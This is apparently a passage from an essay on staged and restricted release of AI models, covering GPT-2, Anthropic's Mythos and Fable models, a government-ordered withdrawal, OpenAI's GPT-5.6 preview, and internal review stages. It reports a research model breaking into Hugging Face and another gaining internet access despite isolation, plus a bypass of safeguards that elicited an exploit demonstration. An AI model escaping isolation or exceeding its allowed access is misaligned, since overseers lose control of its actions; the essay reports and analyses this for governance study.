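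Another objection was that GPT-2's text was too hard to steer to be useful for propaganda. This was true of GPT-2, but Grover and another new model could already write to a given headline. Someone judging GPT-2 by itself could reasonably have released it at once, while anyone considering where the research was heading would have correctly expected far more persuasive models. Withholding one early model for nine months was still a weak response to that prospect, since other groups could continue the research without it.

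The best argument for the experiment may be that it was useful practice. Whittlestone and Ovadya note that developing rules for publication can be worthwhile even if current systems don't need them, as long as more dangerous ones are likely to follow soon. Seven years later, more dangerous systems had been developed.

### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it would not release to the public. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) explains that the model could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. Defenders could use this ability to repair the flaws, but attackers could use it to break in.

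Anthropic therefore offered the model to organisations that maintain important software, on condition that they used it only for cybersecurity. *Project Glasswing* names Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase among the launch partners, and more than 40 other organisations got access. The company promised up to $100 million in free use of the model and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, thought the restriction sounded necessary. He notes in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (2026) that the model had already found thousands of serious flaws.

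This was disclosure to those who can fix the problem, but on a larger scale than usual. A researcher who finds one flaw can tell one company, but a model that finds thousands can keep finding more, so its developer can't simply publish a list and wait for the patches. Giving defenders the model early lets them search their own software before attackers have anything as good. In terms of the invented decision, the stage was valuable mainly because it could reduce the harm, and Apple's engineers were unlikely to show how criminals would use the model.

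Anthropic states in the system card that its decision to restrict the model did not stem from its Responsible Scaling Policy, which contains its capability thresholds. Its overall conclusion was that catastrophic risks remained low. The most prominent withholding of an AI model since GPT-2 was therefore based on a separate judgement about one ability. That is to Anthropic's credit if the judgement was sound, but the company could have released the model without breaking its own rules.

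Anthropic had also staged the model's release inside the company. It was worried enough about an early version to spend 24 hours checking the model's behaviour before making it widely available to staff on 24 February.

The public got a model of this class within about two months. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) describes the 9 June launch of Fable 5, which had safeguards to block hacking and questions about sensitive biology. Glasswing partners received Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards. Anthropic could therefore give different users access to different capabilities without training two models, which it could not have done by publishing the weights.

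Anthropic has kept this arrangement. Its *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes a model available only to vetted security teams and life scientists, while Fable 5.2, the same model with safeguards, is on general release. Separate programmes vet the security teams and the life scientists.

### A forced withdrawal

The American government had Fable 5 and Mythos 5 taken offline three days after their release. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, reports that the Commerce Department used export controls to order Anthropic to cut off every foreign national, including those in the United States and the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone.

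Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) complained that the government's letter contained no details of the security concern. The company later learned more about the cause. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that researchers at Amazon had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to demonstrate how to exploit one.

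Anthropic's main defence was that weaker models could do much the same. In its tests, several could identify the same flaws, and every model it tried could produce the same demonstration. If that is right, the bypass gave attackers almost nothing new. Anthropic also argued that no developer can yet make a model immune to such tricks, and that a rule requiring a recall over a narrow bypass would therefore stop nearly all new releases.

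Officials could have had a reason to act anyway, because even a bypass that exposes only minor abilities is evidence that the safeguards have gaps. A worse bypass might expose the abilities that Anthropic had withheld in April. On that view, the government was judging Fable 5 by what somebody might get out of it later, while Anthropic was judging one bypass by its immediate effects. But the government did not explain its concern in the letter, so the letter doesn't show whether officials reasoned this way.

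On 26 June the government allowed some American organisations to use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to users around the world the next day. By then Anthropic had trained an additional filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time. The filter also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. Government researchers tested the safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that they were extremely strong.

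The episode shows that hosted access is easy to reverse. Anthropic could withdraw a model from a very large number of users in an evening, repair the safeguards and restore it in under three weeks. If it had published the weights, no government order could have withdrawn the model. But people who had built their work around the models, including defenders, lost access without warning because of a concern that may have been small.

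Export control was also ill-suited here, as it was for the Dutch government in 2012. It separates people by nationality, which is a poor guide to who will misuse a model. Anthropic accepts that governments should be able to block unsafe releases but wants a transparent process set out in law.

### GPT-5.6 and the limited preview

During this dispute, on 26 June, OpenAI announced its next release, GPT-5.6, whose strongest version was Sol. At the government's request, it first gave access to a small group. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that the group was about 20 companies and that the government had approved them. OpenAI said only that it had shared the participants' names with the government.

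Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI called its arrangement voluntary, in contrast with the order to Anthropic. An executive order earlier that month had directed agencies to create a voluntary system for companies to give the government access to powerful models up to 30 days before release. But OpenAI may not have felt very free to refuse, since its competitor had lost its newest models overnight two weeks earlier.

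OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) objected to making such limits permanent because they keep the best tools from users and defenders. Sol had not reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, but OpenAI acknowledged that tests can't cover every way of using a model or combining it with other tools. It cited this uncertainty and Sol's greater abilities as reasons for stronger safeguards and a phased release. This is close to judging by capability, since tests of the model alone would have permitted a wider launch.

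OpenAI also said that outside experts would keep trying to break the safeguards during the preview, and that it hoped to learn from partners whether the safeguards got in the way of legitimate work. The company needed both groups because partners are well suited to noticing such interference but badly suited to breaking safeguards.

The preview lasted twelve days. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on 8 July that the administration had lifted the restrictions after more tests by the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation and further meetings with the company. Twelve days is enough time to try known attacks on safeguards, but hardly enough to discover what criminals would invent over a year.

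### Reviews before a model leaves the laboratory

In July, while officials were deciding who could use GPT-5.6, a different OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face. It was mainly an internal research model, which OpenAI had not released and had no plans to release, so limits on customer access could not have prevented the break-in.

OpenAI now applies stages much earlier. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, covers research, internal use and external release. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on the document, reports that the model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before moving to the next stage.

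During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolating the model from the internet and monitoring it, because the company doesn't yet trust the model's behaviour. The risk rises sharply when staff start using the model, since it can then reach the internet and the company's messages and source code. Before giving staff access, OpenAI tests how the model behaves and how easily people can monitor it. Public release exposes the model to users who want to cause harm, so the company adds further tests, including outside tests for its most capable models, and investigates suspicious accounts after release. It also limits some abilities to vetted security experts and life scientists.

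These reviews fit the logic of the invented decision fairly well, because each stage can supply evidence about the next. Staff using a model for real work may expose bad behaviour that a laboratory test missed. Detection also has to lead to action, as an incident on 20 September shows. A research model gained limited access to the internet, and the monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes. A person began checking three minutes later, but the work continued for two and a half hours. OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. It has since built a system that stops a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

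But the company still does the reviews itself. An internal safety group may examine the decisions, and a committee of the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that oversees the company, supervises them. There is some evidence that the committee uses its powers. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group campaigning over OpenAI's structure, quotes court testimony from the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, that it had twice formally requested a delay to a model. Outsiders can't judge from that whether two requests were the right number.

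### Unequal access

Every option short of full publication denies some people access. Whittlestone and Ovadya warn that restricting AI research may give a few rich companies and countries disproportionate control over it. The June order to Anthropic divided people by nationality, and the first partners in Project Glasswing included some of the largest companies in the world.

The effects depend on what the privileged group does with its access. If Microsoft uses a model to repair Windows, a small clinic that runs Windows benefits without using the model itself. The clinic gets no such help with software that only it uses, and it would be worse off if attackers obtained a similar model while it was still waiting for access. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes a "defender's window", a period, perhaps brief, in which AI gives defenders an advantage. That is a reason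 to give smaller defenders access quickly as well as to restrict everyone else.

Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than fifteen countries to its programme. Mythos 5.2 costs about a third as much to use as Mythos Preview did at the start. But a small hospital or a university in a poor country may find it harder to pass the checks than to pay the price. A fair system needs criteria that applicants can read, timely decisions and somebody to hear appeals.

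In biology, unequal access can also discourage countries from sharing virus samples, which was a worry in the bird flu dispute.

### Weaker scrutiny and commercial motives

If only chosen partners can use a model, other researchers can't check its developer's claims and may miss the chance to find faults. Anthropic and its outside testers had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards before launch, yet Amazon's report of a bypass reached the government within three days of the public release. The bypass may have been minor, but a larger and more varied group of users will try things that a small group won't.

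A developer can give some outsiders access without giving it to everyone. In November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four organisations, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, would independently assess its models, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. The arrangements include a dispute process and rules on conflicts of interest and publication. This answers part of the objection, because assessors inside the company can see far more than the public can. But it doesn't replace hundreds of independent researchers with their own ideas about what to test, and the company still chooses whom to let in.

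Secrecy can also be good for business. GPT-2's critics noticed that calling a model too dangerous to release makes it sound impressive, and Whittlestone and Ovadya warn that laboratories might use the risk of misuse as an excuse to keep their advances to themselves. Anthropic had some commercial reasons to restrict Mythos Preview, since doing so attracted attention and deepened ties with large customers. But the company also gave up sales to everyone else and gave away a great deal of computing time.

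Motives are hard to prove, and a company can make a correct decision for selfish reasons, so it is more useful to ask whether the company would make the same decision if its interests changed. Whittlestone and Ovadya suggest established procedures and institutions to give publication decisions more legitimacy. If a developer states in advance what would justify a restriction and what would end it, outsiders can notice when it withholds a harmless model or releases a dangerous one. The temptation to release a dangerous model is probably stronger when a competitor has just launched something better.

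### Leaks

Restricted access also works only as long as the people who have it don't share it. *Anthropic Restricts Claude Mythos AI Access Through Project Glasswing for Security Research*, a page on the news aggregator FeedBagel, carries a headline reporting that unauthorised users had gained access to the model. The headline is weak evidence of what they did with it, but a leak from a programme of this size would not be surprising.

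Suppose each organisation has an independent 1 per cent chance of giving an outsider access. With 50 organisations, the chance that at least one does is about 40 per cent. With 200, roughly the size of Project Glasswing after its expansion, it is about 87 per cent. Widening access to make it fairer therefore makes a leak more likely, unless the new members are more careful than the old ones.

A leak reduces the value of a stage but doesn't necessarily destroy it. In the invented decision, suppose that a dangerous model has a one-in-ten chance of leaking during the limited stage and causing the full loss of 300. The expected loss is 0.1 × 0.1 × 300 = 3, which lowers the value from 15.5 to 12.5. That figure assumes the worst kind of leak, in which someone steals the weights. The theft in effect publishes the model and ends every later stage the company had planned. If an outsider only borrows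 a partner's account, the company can close the account and examine what happened.
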